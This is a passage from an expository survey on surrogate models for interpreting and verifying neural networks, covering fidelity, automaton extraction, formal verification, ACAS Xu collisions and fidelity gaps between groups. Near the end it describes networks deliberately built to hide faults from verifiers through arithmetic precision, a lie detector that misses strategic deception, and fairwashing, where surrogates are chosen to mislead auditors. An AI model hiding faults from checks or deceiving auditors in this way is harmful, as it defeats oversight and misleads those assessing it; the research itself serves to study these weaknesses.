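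A surrogate can also have high fidelity without high reward, or the reverse, outside constructed examples. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, measured both for surrogates of Atari-playing networks. A logistic regression agreed with its network on 82.9% of states in *Ms. Pac-Man* but played poorly. A decision tree agreed with a different network on only 54.7% of states in *Road Runner* but scored higher than that network. The comparison is loose because the games and networks differ. The tree would be a good replacement for its network but a poor guide to why the network acts as it does.

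### Copying the network's mistakes

Eshbaugh found that linear surrogates can lose their networks' advantage. His linearity score is the $R^2$ between a network's outputs and the linear model that fits them best. On synthetic data that followed the curve $x\sin x$, the score was −0.01, which made it clear that a straight line could not imitate the network. The medical insurance network's score of 0.92 was more misleading. Its surrogate predicted the true costs with an $R^2$ of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data.

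Some loss was to be expected. A direct least-squares fit has the lowest squared error of any linear model on the data used to fit it, so no linear surrogate can beat it there. The source of the loss is more informative. If $L$ stands for fitting a linear model to a set of targets and $y$ for the true values, then on the same inputs

$$L(f)=L(y)+L(f-y)$$

The surrogate is thus the direct fit plus a linear approximation of the network's errors. It leaves out the nonlinear patterns that made the network better than a linear model.

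Eshbaugh's third data set, on California house prices, shows that a surrogate can predict better or worse than its network at the same fidelity. He trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 both there and in the richest 10% of cases. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. In the richest group, the surrogate's error was 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the network.

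This has a direct consequence for detecting failures. One simple detector flags every input on which the surrogate and the network disagree. Each error it catches is a disagreement, so its recall, the share of the network's errors that it flags, has a ceiling:

$$\text{recall}\;\le\;\frac{1-\text{fidelity}}{\text{error rate of the network}}$$

An error detector can flag the inputs on which a surrogate disagrees with the network. If the network is wrong on 5% of inputs and the surrogate's fidelity is 99%, the detector flags only 1% of inputs, so it catches at most a fifth of the errors. If the surrogate is a perfect copy, it catches none. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the detector would have caught about 10% of the network's errors, and nearly three-quarters of its flags would have been false alarms.

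A cleverer detector cannot solve this problem by using the copy's outputs differently, because it could compute the same things from the network's own outputs. Telling right answers from wrong ones requires some information about the truth, such as labelled failures, a rule about which outputs are acceptable, or an expert. In the diabetes example, the expert was the physician who commented on the rule about fungal infections. Copying the mistake was useful there because a person was going to read the tree, but it would have been useless to a detector that relied on disagreement between the two models.

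### A surrogate for testing self-driving cars

In some tests, the surrogate's whole purpose is to make the same mistakes as the original network. In a self-driving car, for example, a detection network turns laser scans into a list of nearby objects, and a planner uses that list to decide when to brake and steer. Developers want to test the planner on a huge number of simulated journeys, but simulating the scans and running the detector is slow.

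Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, replaced both with a small network. Its inputs include each object's true position and size and how much of it is hidden from view. It outputs the probability that the detector would notice the object and the likely error in the reported position. The researchers trained it on the detector's outputs, but their aim was for the planner to behave as it would with the real detector:

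$$p(g(s))\approx p(f(x))$$

Here $p$ is the planner, $x$ the simulated scan and $s$ the short description of the scene.

In the first test, the car follows a faster vehicle that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car. The researchers also tried three simpler substitutes for the detector.

| What the planner receives | Strongest braking (1 = maximum) | Time of strongest braking |
|---|---|---|
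| The real detector's output | 1 | 13.5 s |
| Small neural surrogate | 1 | 13.5 s |
| Logistic regression that predicts missed objects | 0.518 | 15.8 s |
| True positions with random errors | 0.378 | 19.0 s |
| True positions | 0.093 | 19.9 s |

The last row has perfect accuracy but is the worst substitute for the real detector. With perfect detection, the planner slows down gently, while the real detector detects the parked car late and forces an emergency stop. The neural surrogate reproduced this delay and cut total computing time per frame from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds.

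In a larger test with a different detector, the car had 60 collisions with other vehicles when it used the detector, 63 with the surrogate and 23 with true positions. The detector and surrogate totals are close, although the crashes may not have happened in the same places. The surrogate matched the detector less well on route completion. The car completed 82% of its route on average with the detector and 94% with the surrogate. The detector sometimes reported an obstacle where there was only street furniture, which disrupted the planning, and the surrogate's design did not allow it to report objects that weren't there. A developer could reasonably use this surrogate to estimate how often the car crashes, but not how often it gets stuck.

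Scores for detectors have the same weakness as fidelity. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes errors that make a motion planner fail even though standard perception scores stay close to their maximum. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed scoring detections by how much they affect the planner's decisions, and found that human judges agreed with this score significantly more often than with existing ones.

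### What task-specific scores require

The main practical objection is that these scores need information that is often missing. Measuring a detector's recall, unlike measuring fidelity, requires known failures. To estimate a recall of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, an engineer needs roughly 100 failures. If the network fails on one input in a thousand, finding that many by random sampling means checking about 100,000 answers against the truth. Application-grounded studies also need experts' time, and Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that such studies are difficult and expensive.

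VIPER uses action values instead of labels, but many networks do not provide action values. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) used the gap between the network's scores for its top two actions. Both measure how strongly the network prefers an action, which can differ from how bad a wrong action would be. If the network is confidently wrong about a dangerous state, these measures would give that state the wrong weight.

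A task score can also become a bad target. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only recognizes explicit admissions of lying, which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. The team advises continuing to test whether success on the task still tracks the real goal, which brings back some of the work that an automatic score was supposed to save.

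A good score on one task also may not carry over to the next. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that planner-based scores for perception can change when the planner does, and that people should compare only scores obtained with the same planner. In VIPER's experiments, one tree achieved the maximum reward on cart-pole, which requires only that the pole stay above a certain height. But neither that tree nor the original network made the system stable, meaning that it would settle at its goal. The researchers had to extract a new tree from a different controller designed for stability.

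The researchers also used a solver to check a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong. The tree had earned the maximum reward in testing, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The researchers added a rule to the tree and proved that the corrected version never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others.

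## The case for confirming or proving results on the original network

The proof about the repaired Pong tree did not extend to the original network, and people who are most cautious about surrogates expect such gaps in general. They use a surrogate to form hypotheses about where a network might fail or why it might be safe, then test or prove those hypotheses on the network itself.

How much work confirmation takes depends on the finding. If the hospital's decision tree sends home a patient with chest pain, an engineer can run the network on the same patient to see whether it does too. If the tree never sends home a patient with chest pain, no single run can show that the network never does either, because the claim covers every such patient. The engineer would need a proof or a large sample of these patients.

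### Extracting an automaton and then checking it

Recurrent neural networks are a convenient test case. They read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep an internal state between symbols, and some of them accept or reject each sequence. An engineer may want to know that such a network never accepts a forbidden sequence, such as a document in which an opening tag has no closing tag after it. The obvious approach is to extract an automaton from the network and run a model checker, a program that explores every path through the automaton to determine whether it accepts any forbidden sequence.

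The model checker's result is exact for the automaton but can be wrong about the network in either direction. The checker may find a forbidden sequence that the automaton accepts but the network rejects, which is a spurious counterexample. It may also find nothing even though the network accepts a forbidden sequence, so the reliability of a "property satisfied" verdict depends on how closely the automaton matches the network.

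Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, proposed using extracted automata in place of the correct classifier when nobody knows the correct rules. They also used automata to judge whether small changes to a sequence had fooled a network. An automaton that had copied one of the network's errors would count that error as correct. The researchers could check how often extraction recovered the right automaton because their experiments used seven simple artificial languages with known rules. An engineer who doesn't know the rules could not make that check.

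### Property-directed verification

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that addresses both errors. It uses $L^*$, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given sequence belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The network can answer questions about single sequences, but nobody can read off whether a whole automaton matches it. The method therefore replaces that second question with a series of checks:

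1. $L^*$ proposes a small automaton that fits the network's answers so far.
2. A model checker looks for a forbidden sequence that the automaton accepts.
3. If it finds one, the method runs the network on that sequence. If the network accepts it, the fault is real and the search ends. If the network rejects it, $L^*$ uses the spurious counterexample to correct the automaton, and the process returns to step 1.
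4. If the model checker finds none, the method draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such sequence goes back to $L^*$ as a correction. If none turns up, the method reports that the network satisfies the property, up to a small statistical error.

The last step does not require high fidelity. The automaton accepts no forbidden sequences, so the verdict is correct as long as the automaton accepts every sequence that the network accepts. The automaton can therefore disagree with the network often without making the verdict wrong, provided that every disagreement is over a harmless sequence that the automaton accepts and the network rejects.

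The researchers compared the method with two alternatives on 138 test cases:

| Method | Mistakes found | Average size of automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of the network | 122 | (no automaton) |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 319 states |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 26 states |

The gap between 109 and 30 supports checking each suggestion on the network during extraction. But each run had a ten-minute limit, and large automata take a long time to extract, so part of the gap is due to speed. With more time, the extract-first method might have found many more mistakes.

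Random sampling found the most mistakes without using a surrogate, so the automaton's main benefit must be something other than the number of mistakes it finds. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, emphasizes that the method finds short counterexamples and can generalize them. If a faulty sequence goes round a loop in the automaton, repeating the loop produces longer sequences that the automaton also accepts, and an engineer can run these on the network. If the network accepts many of them, it probably has a systematic fault, such as losing track of an open tag, rather than an isolated one.

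The statistical error in step 4 depends on the number of random sequences, which the extended version gives as

$$N=\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of sequences on which the network may still break the property and $\gamma$ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. The 2020 paper prints this formula with $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ exchanged. This made no difference to its experiments, which set both to 0.0005, but it could mislead anyone who chose different values. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the correct formula requires about 1.8 million sequences and the misprinted one about 1,500. With 1,500 sequences and no violation, one can only be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.002, twice the intended limit. (The correct formula is very conservative, since about 3,000 sequences without a violation would be enough.)

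### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) had already combined $L^*$ with a trained network, but without a property to guide the search. They compared the automaton from $L^*$ with a second one built by dividing the network's internal states into regions. When the two automata conflicted, they ran the network on the sequences involved. If the network contradicted the $L^*$ automaton, they used the counterexample to correct that automaton. Otherwise they divided the regions of the second automaton more finely.

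One of their networks recognized simple email addresses and was right on all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. The method showed that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. It found each of them in less than four seconds. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds except one the researchers had supplied. Random sampling probably did so much worse here than in the 138 test cases because only a tiny fraction of all strings look anything like an email address.

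The automata that led to these errors were poor copies of the network. After about three minutes, $L^*$ produced one with 134 states that classified the training examples barely better than random guessing. Anyone selecting surrogates by fidelity would have discarded it. The search still exposed real errors because Weiss and colleagues took every classification from the network itself.

The same method revealed an error in a network that recognizes balanced parentheses. The network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training examples, but it accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses. The final automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training examples.

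Weiss and colleagues could recognize these errors because they knew what counts as an email address or a balanced string. As Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge, many tasks have no written rule for what is correct, so a person has to judge each suspected error.

The search also cannot show that a network has no errors, because it ends when the two automata agree, and both may still differ from the network. In one experiment, it ended with a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

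### When a proof carries over

A proof about a surrogate can establish something about the network if there is a limit on how far apart their outputs can be. Suppose that the network $f$ gives each patient a risk score, and that every patient in some region $D$, such as all adults with chest pain, must receive a score of at least $c$. If

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le e \quad\text{and}\quad g(x)\ge c+e \quad\text{for every } x\in D,$$

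then $f(x)\ge g(x)-e\ge c$ for every patient in the region. With a threshold of 0.5 and an $e$ of 0.03, the surrogate has to score every such patient at 0.53 or higher. If it scores even one of them below 0.47, the network certainly breaks the requirement. If its lowest score is between those values, the surrogate cannot settle the question. For a classifier whose class scores are each within $e$ of the network's, the surrogate's top score has to lead the others by more than $2e$ to guarantee the same label.

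Average agreement on a sample does not provide such an $e$. A mean gap of 0.001 on 10,000 patients is compatible with perfect agreement on 9,990 of them and a gap of 1 on the other ten. Even the largest gap in the sample sets no limit for patients outside it. To fill in the space between samples, an engineer has to know how quickly the gap can change. If it changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance and every point in $D$ lies within a distance $h$ of a sampled point, then

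$$e\le\max_{x\in X}|f(x)-g(x)|+Kh$$

Finding a reliable $K$ requires an analysis of the network's weights. The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Testing ten values per input takes 100,000 samples for a network with five inputs, but $10^{784}$ for one that reads a 28-by-28-pixel image.

### Over-approximation and refinement

If a surrogate over-approximates the original network, we don't need to know how close the two are. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) build such a surrogate for requirements of the form "the output never exceeds $c$". They merge neurons to make a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's on every input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds $c$, neither does the original's.

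In a small example adapted from theirs, two neurons feed the output, both inputs are between 0 and 1, and $R(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=8R(4x_1-x_2)+4R(2x_1-3x_2)$$

To merge the neurons, one keeps the larger of each pair of incoming weights (4 instead of 2, and −1 instead of −3) and adds the outgoing weights:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=12R(4x_1-x_2)$$

Because the inputs cannot be negative, $g$ is never below $f$. The highest value of $g$ is 48, at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, which proves that $f$ never exceeds 50. If the requirement is that $f$ never exceeds 45, a verifier will return that input as a counterexample. But $f$ is only 40 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The algorithm then splits the merged neuron and checks again.

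Keeping the larger incoming weights is safe only when a higher value in the merged neuron raises the final output. The algorithm therefore first divides the neurons into up to four types, according to the sign of their outgoing weights and whether they raise or lower the output, and merges only neurons of the same type. This division can make the network four times as large before any merging. After a spurious counterexample, the algorithm looks for an original neuron whose incoming weights and value differ greatly from those of the merged neuron, and splits it off. The process must end, because enough splits restore the original network.

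Elboher and colleagues tried this on 90 verification problems from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. With a limit of 20 hours per problem, a standard verifier solved 35 of them alone and 58 with the abstraction. On the problems that both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The benefit was less clear on 900 problems about whether a small change to an input could change the advice. The verifier solved 893 alone and only 805 with the abstraction, though the abstraction usually made it much faster. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such methods are useful only if they reach a conclusion before refining the surrogate back into the original network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) used the same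 cycle with CORA, a verification toolbox whose abstract models need not have the structure of a standard network.

In the two-neuron example, $g$ is a poor copy of $f$, with an error of 8 where the true output is 40. It can still be used to prove the limit of 50 because it is never lower than $f$. A surrogate that was sometimes too low could not support the proof without a known $e$, even if its average error were much smaller.

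### Probabilistic bounds

Engineers who cannot construct an over-approximation may settle for a guarantee that covers most inputs. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this for extracted automata. If an automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of sequences, the chance that $m$ random sequences reveal no disagreement is at most

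$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant. If $m$ is at least $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ and no disagreement appears, one can be confident at level $1-\delta$ that the automaton and the network disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of sequences. If the automaton then satisfies a property, the network violates it on at most that share. Mayr and colleagues extracted an automaton from a network that recognizes balanced brackets and tested it on an average of about 203,000 sequences. The whole process took ten seconds on average and brought $\varepsilon$ down to 0.000026, with 99.5% confidence.

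The bound covers every property that someone might later check on the same automaton, and defenders of fidelity cite this as the advantage of close agreement. But for a single property chosen in advance, an engineer would have the same bound without the automaton if they ran the same number of random sequences through the network and saw no violation.

Even with a small $\varepsilon$, a violation found in the automaton may not occur in the network. Mayr and colleagues avoid this by using $L^*$ to learn only the sequences that the network accepts and the property forbids. If the resulting automaton accepts any sequence, the network accepted at least one forbidden sequence during learning, so it certainly violates the property. If the automaton accepts nothing and passes the random test, the bound applies as before.

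Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for numerical outputs. An engineer runs the surrogate and the network on $n$ fresh inputs, sorts the gaps between their outputs from smallest to largest, and takes the gap $q$ at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 24 inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 23rd gap. For a new input from the same source, the gap is at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the surrogate clears a threshold by at least $q$ on every input, the network clears it on a new input with at least that probability.

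*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses a surrogate in this way to estimate the range of outputs that a network can produce. Its toy example uses a network with 60 hidden layers and pads the range by the third-largest error on 200,000 calibration inputs. The chance that more than 1 input in 10,000 falls outside the padded range is then less than one in a million. This range was tighter than that of a simpler method with the same guarantee. A better surrogate can help because smaller errors require less padding.

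These guarantees hold only for inputs from the source used in calibration. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) shows how badly they can fail elsewhere, though its surrogates imitate physics solvers, not neural networks. It reports 90% conformal intervals for two neural surrogates that estimated electrical impedance. Within the calibrated range, the intervals contained the true value in all 12 tests for one surrogate and 10 of 12 for the other. Outside that range, they contained it in none of 8 tests. The paper also reports certified intervals, which bound the error of each output separately, and all of them contained the true value. But even within the calibrated range, the certified intervals for these neural surrogates were at least 100 times as wide as the impedance itself, too wide to be of much practical use.

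### A collision-avoidance system that matched closely

Engineers can also deploy the surrogate itself, as with VIPER's verified trees, so that the proof applies directly to the model in use. The drawback is that the surrogate may perform worse than the original network. ACAS Xu illustrates both the risk of trusting a close match and the possibility of deploying a version that engineers can verify.

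The original ACAS Xu was a lookup table. For each of 120 million combinations of distances, angles, speeds and other conditions, it held scores for five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained networks to imitate the table, so the networks were themselves surrogates.

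The first version, a single large network of 2.4 megabytes, chose a different instruction from the table in only 2.02% of the table's states, but it agreed with the table in just 90–94% of the states where the table called for a turn. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. The researchers later replaced the large network with 45 small ones to make the system faster, and the final set also had a slightly lower collision risk than an updated table. They warned that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

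*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) then examined an early set of 45 such networks. Earlier proofs had mostly concerned single outputs, such as whether the networks output a turn instruction when another aircraft is straight ahead. Bak and Tran studied whole encounters, in which each instruction changes the aircraft's position and therefore affects the next instruction. They made the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each instruction instantly, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.

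They made the problem finite by rounding the state of the encounter before the networks received it, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. They started from every possible collision, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude within 500 feet of each other, and worked backwards one second at a time. If they could trace a collision back to a starting point outside the system's operating range, they replayed the encounter without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the steps smaller and tried again. This is the same cycle as in property-directed verification, but here the surrogate is the rounded system.

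The search usually took less than a minute to produce a collision that also occurred without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the networks turned it back into it. Random simulation was much less effective. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference changed during the encounter, the average was 0.07. In the collisions found by 150 million same-altitude simulations, the network-controlled aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, while Bak and Tran's method found a collision at 882.

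Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system was safe when the controlled aircraft's speed was restricted to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the unrounded networks, but an operator could deploy the system with the rounding step, usually with a small loss of performance. The method again found a collision in the unrounded system at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

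Bak and Tran tested the networks, not the table, so their results do not show that compression caused the collisions. Some of the faults may come from the table. In one encounter, a fast aircraft approached a slow one from outside the operating range, and the first turn came too late. Bak and Tran suggested extending the range or adding a "do not turn" instruction, both of which would change the system's design. Another collision looks more like a network fault. The instruction switched from a weak left to a strong right turn as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction but opposite extremes of the network's input. Whatever the cause, close agreement with the table and a low average risk in simulation had not ruled out these collisions.

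### Proofs about idealized arithmetic

Even a proof about the original network's equations may be a proof about a surrogate, because most verifiers treat a network as a function over exact real numbers, while computers round numbers as they calculate. In exact arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ equals 1, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0 because it cannot store $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. The order of the operations can also change the result.

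Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this to hide faults in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They added a neuron that detects the precision of the computer's arithmetic and makes the network give wrong answers at a particular precision. One such network was right on 98.11% of test images with 64-bit numbers and on 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another reacted to the order of additions. On one graphics processor, it was right on 0.11% of images when it processed them one at a time and on 98.11% in groups of ten.

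The researchers tested eight verifiers, and all of them missed both the precision-dependent fault and the hardest version of the order-dependent fault. However, that version did not become active in any of the eight computing environments they tried.

These networks are deliberate attacks, so the results do not mean that ordinary networks behave very differently from their equations. For an ordinary network, an engineer with a proven limit on the rounding error could use it as the $e$ in the margin rule. The attacks matter more when verifying a network from an untrusted supplier. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier would have to follow the precision, rounding and order of operations of the computer that runs the network to rule them out. This is feasible if the computer always performs the operations in the same order, but many parallel processors do not. The researchers do not offer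 such a verifier, but they mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as a possible alternative.

For anyone who wants to confirm a surrogate's findings, the original network is the deployed program running on its actual hardware. Checking a suspected fault in that system is easy, but proving that it has no faults is harder than proving the same for the equations that define the network.

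### Using an interpretable model from the start

Cynthia Rudin drew a stronger conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a surrogate that matched its network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. Any other surrogate must be wrong about the network on some inputs, and a doctor or judge who relies on it cannot tell which ones. For high-stakes decisions, she therefore recommended training a model that people can understand and using it directly.

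Rudin also disputed that such models are usually less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that some US courts use.

Eshbaugh's medical insurance data offer some support for both Rudin and her critics. The linear model trained directly on the costs was more accurate than the linear copy of the network, so someone who wants a linear model should train one on the data. But choosing that model over the network would have meant giving up some accuracy.

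The main reply to Rudin is that for many tasks no interpretable model performs well enough, particularly when the inputs are images, sound or text. Rudin pointed to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples as a way to build interpretability into a network. That may help people designing a new system, but auditors and regulators often have to assess a network that someone else has already built. They cannot replace it, so they still need to decide which of a surrogate's findings to check on the original network.

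## Rare inputs, minority groups and surrogates chosen to hide a fault

Dangerous inputs tend to be rare, so they contribute little to a surrogate's average fidelity over all inputs. People who rely on fidelity expect that if the average is high enough, the surrogate will also match the network on dangerous inputs. The average has to be higher when those inputs are rarer.

Suppose that a network flags a share $p$ of inputs as dangerous and that a surrogate agrees with the network on a share $F$ of all inputs. Recall here means the share of the network's flags that the surrogate repeats. Every flag that the surrogate misses is a disagreement, and disagreements make up only $1-F$ of all inputs, so

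$$\text{recall}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-F}{p}$$

If the network flags one patient in 200, then $p$ is 0.5%. A surrogate that never flags anyone has a fidelity of 99.5% and a recall of zero.

| Fidelity | Guaranteed recall when $p$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 99% | None |
| 99.5% | None |
| 99.9% | 80% |
| 99.95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

The bound describes the worst case. A surrogate with 99% fidelity may repeat every flag if all its disagreements are false alarms. Fidelity combines both kinds of error. If $r$ is the recall and $s$ is the share of unflagged inputs that the surrogate also leaves unflagged, then

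$$F=p\,r+(1-p)\,s$$

When $p$ is 0.5%, raising recall from zero to 100% adds half a percentage point to fidelity. Removing a few false alarms among the healthy patients adds as much. This problem did not arise for the trees that exposed shortcuts in network-traffic classifiers, because those shortcuts affected most of the traffic.

### Testing only the flagged inputs

If a surrogate agrees with the network on all $n$ random inputs, the rule of three limits their disagreement rate to about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To guarantee 90% recall in the hospital, disagreement has to stay below 0.05%, and showing this takes about 6,000 random tests without a disagreement. If the engineer tests only patients whom the network flags, about 30 such tests are enough, because the surrogate then has to miss fewer than 10% of those patients.

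The two tests contain about the same amount of useful evidence. Among 6,000 random patients, the network flags about 30, and the other 5,970 don't help measure recall. They can also distort the result, because a single harmless false alarm by the surrogate counts as a disagreement. The smaller test saves little work if the engineer has to run the network on 6,000 patients to find the 30 it flags, but a hospital that logs past alarms already has a list of flagged patients.

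Fidelity measured only on inputs the network flags is the same as recall. A surrogate that flags everybody has perfect recall, so the evaluation must also count false alarms. Someone who maximizes agreement would say the 30 tests measure fidelity on well-chosen inputs, while someone who judges surrogates by their task would call the result a task score. They would run the same tests and get the same number, but disagree about whether one can choose the inputs before knowing what the surrogate is for. VIPER similarly emphasizes the inputs that matter most by giving extra weight to critical states.

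None of these tests says anything about dangerous patients whom the network itself fails to flag.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

The bound also applies to groups of people. If overall fidelity is $F$ and a group makes up a share $q$ of the population, fidelity within the group can be as low as $1-(1-F)/q$. With an overall fidelity of 95%, a group that makes up a tenth of the population could have a fidelity of only 50%.

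In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the size of such gaps. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four data sets and explained these models with LIME, SHAP, decision trees and additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature. Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case. The table gives the results for the neural networks.

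| Data | Prediction | Groups | LIME: worst group below average | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | Earns over $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 points | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law school | Passes the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Intensive care | Dies in the unit | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Criminal records | Reoffends | Race (2 groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were small on two data sets and large on one. The exact size of the largest gap, 21.4 points, is uncertain because the test set contained only about 2,000 law students in five groups, and the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. SHAP had a gap only when the researchers restricted it to fewer features, because its explanations add up exactly to the model's output when it uses all of them.

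The group with the worst explanations is not always the minority. In the census data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and the worse group was 6.9 points below the average. With two groups, the worse group's distance from the average equals the other group's share of the population times the difference between them. That share is about a third here (6.9 / 20.6), so the group with the worse explanations was the two-thirds majority, men.

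Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how these errors affect a surrogate used to judge fairness. A common measure of unfairness is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Let $D(f)$ be that difference for the network, $D(g)$ the difference for the surrogate, and $\varepsilon(x)=g(x)-f(x)$ the surrogate's error, where 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". Then

$$D(g)-D(f)=\text{mean of }\varepsilon\text{ in group A}-\text{mean of }\varepsilon\text{ in group B}$$

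The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose fidelity is 95% in both groups, so the fidelity gap between them is zero. If every error in group A turns an acceptance into a rejection and every error in group B turns a rejection into an acceptance, the surrogate can conceal a 10-point advantage in acceptance rate for group A.

Attempts to close fidelity gaps have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps on three data sets but not on the criminal records. Giving each group equal weight when training the decision trees did not help consistently. When the researchers retrained the law-school network to treat racial groups more alike, the tree's average fidelity gap between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap in ROC AUC, which measures how well the surrogate's scores separate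 the students the network predicts will pass from those it predicts will fail, rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

A later simulation suggests why rebalancing does so little. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) generated 20,000 artificial people and varied one possible cause at a time. Reducing a group's share of the training data to as little as 5% produced fidelity gaps of at most 1.6 points. When an input had a different relationship to the outcome in each group, the gap reached 27.6 points. Adding examples of a group does not help much if the network's rule for that group is too complicated for a simple surrogate to express. The researchers also found a difference of this kind between men and women in the census data, where gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points remained after they trained on equal numbers of each.

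Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, looked for similar gaps in five language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They used measures of quality other than agreement between outputs, such as how much the model's confidence fell when they removed the words an explanation had marked as important. Many of their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words. Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, explanation method, measure and random seed, 72.4% had a statistically significant difference between the sexes. In 54.8%, the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The differences were most common when the model's task was to identify gender, so they may be smaller in ordinary use.

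It is less clear how much harm these gaps do. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations of a law-school model, and estimated that unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. But they used studies of a different task to set how much the officer relies on explanations.

### Surrogates chosen to look fair

The gaps described so far arose by accident, but a company under investigation might also choose a surrogate because it hides a fault. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues named this fairwashing, which means creating a false impression that a model respects a value such as fairness. In their main scenario, a group of people complains about a company's decisions, and the company explains those decisions with an interpretable surrogate that is fairer than its real model.

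The researchers wrote an algorithm, LaundryML, to find such surrogates. It searches through rule lists, which are series of if-then rules applied in order, for those with low values of

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement}+\beta\times\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

Here $K$ is the number of rules, and the user sets the weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$. Unfairness is the absolute difference between the groups' acceptance rates. The algorithm produced 50 candidates for each setting. The researchers picked the candidate with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the unfairness of the real model.

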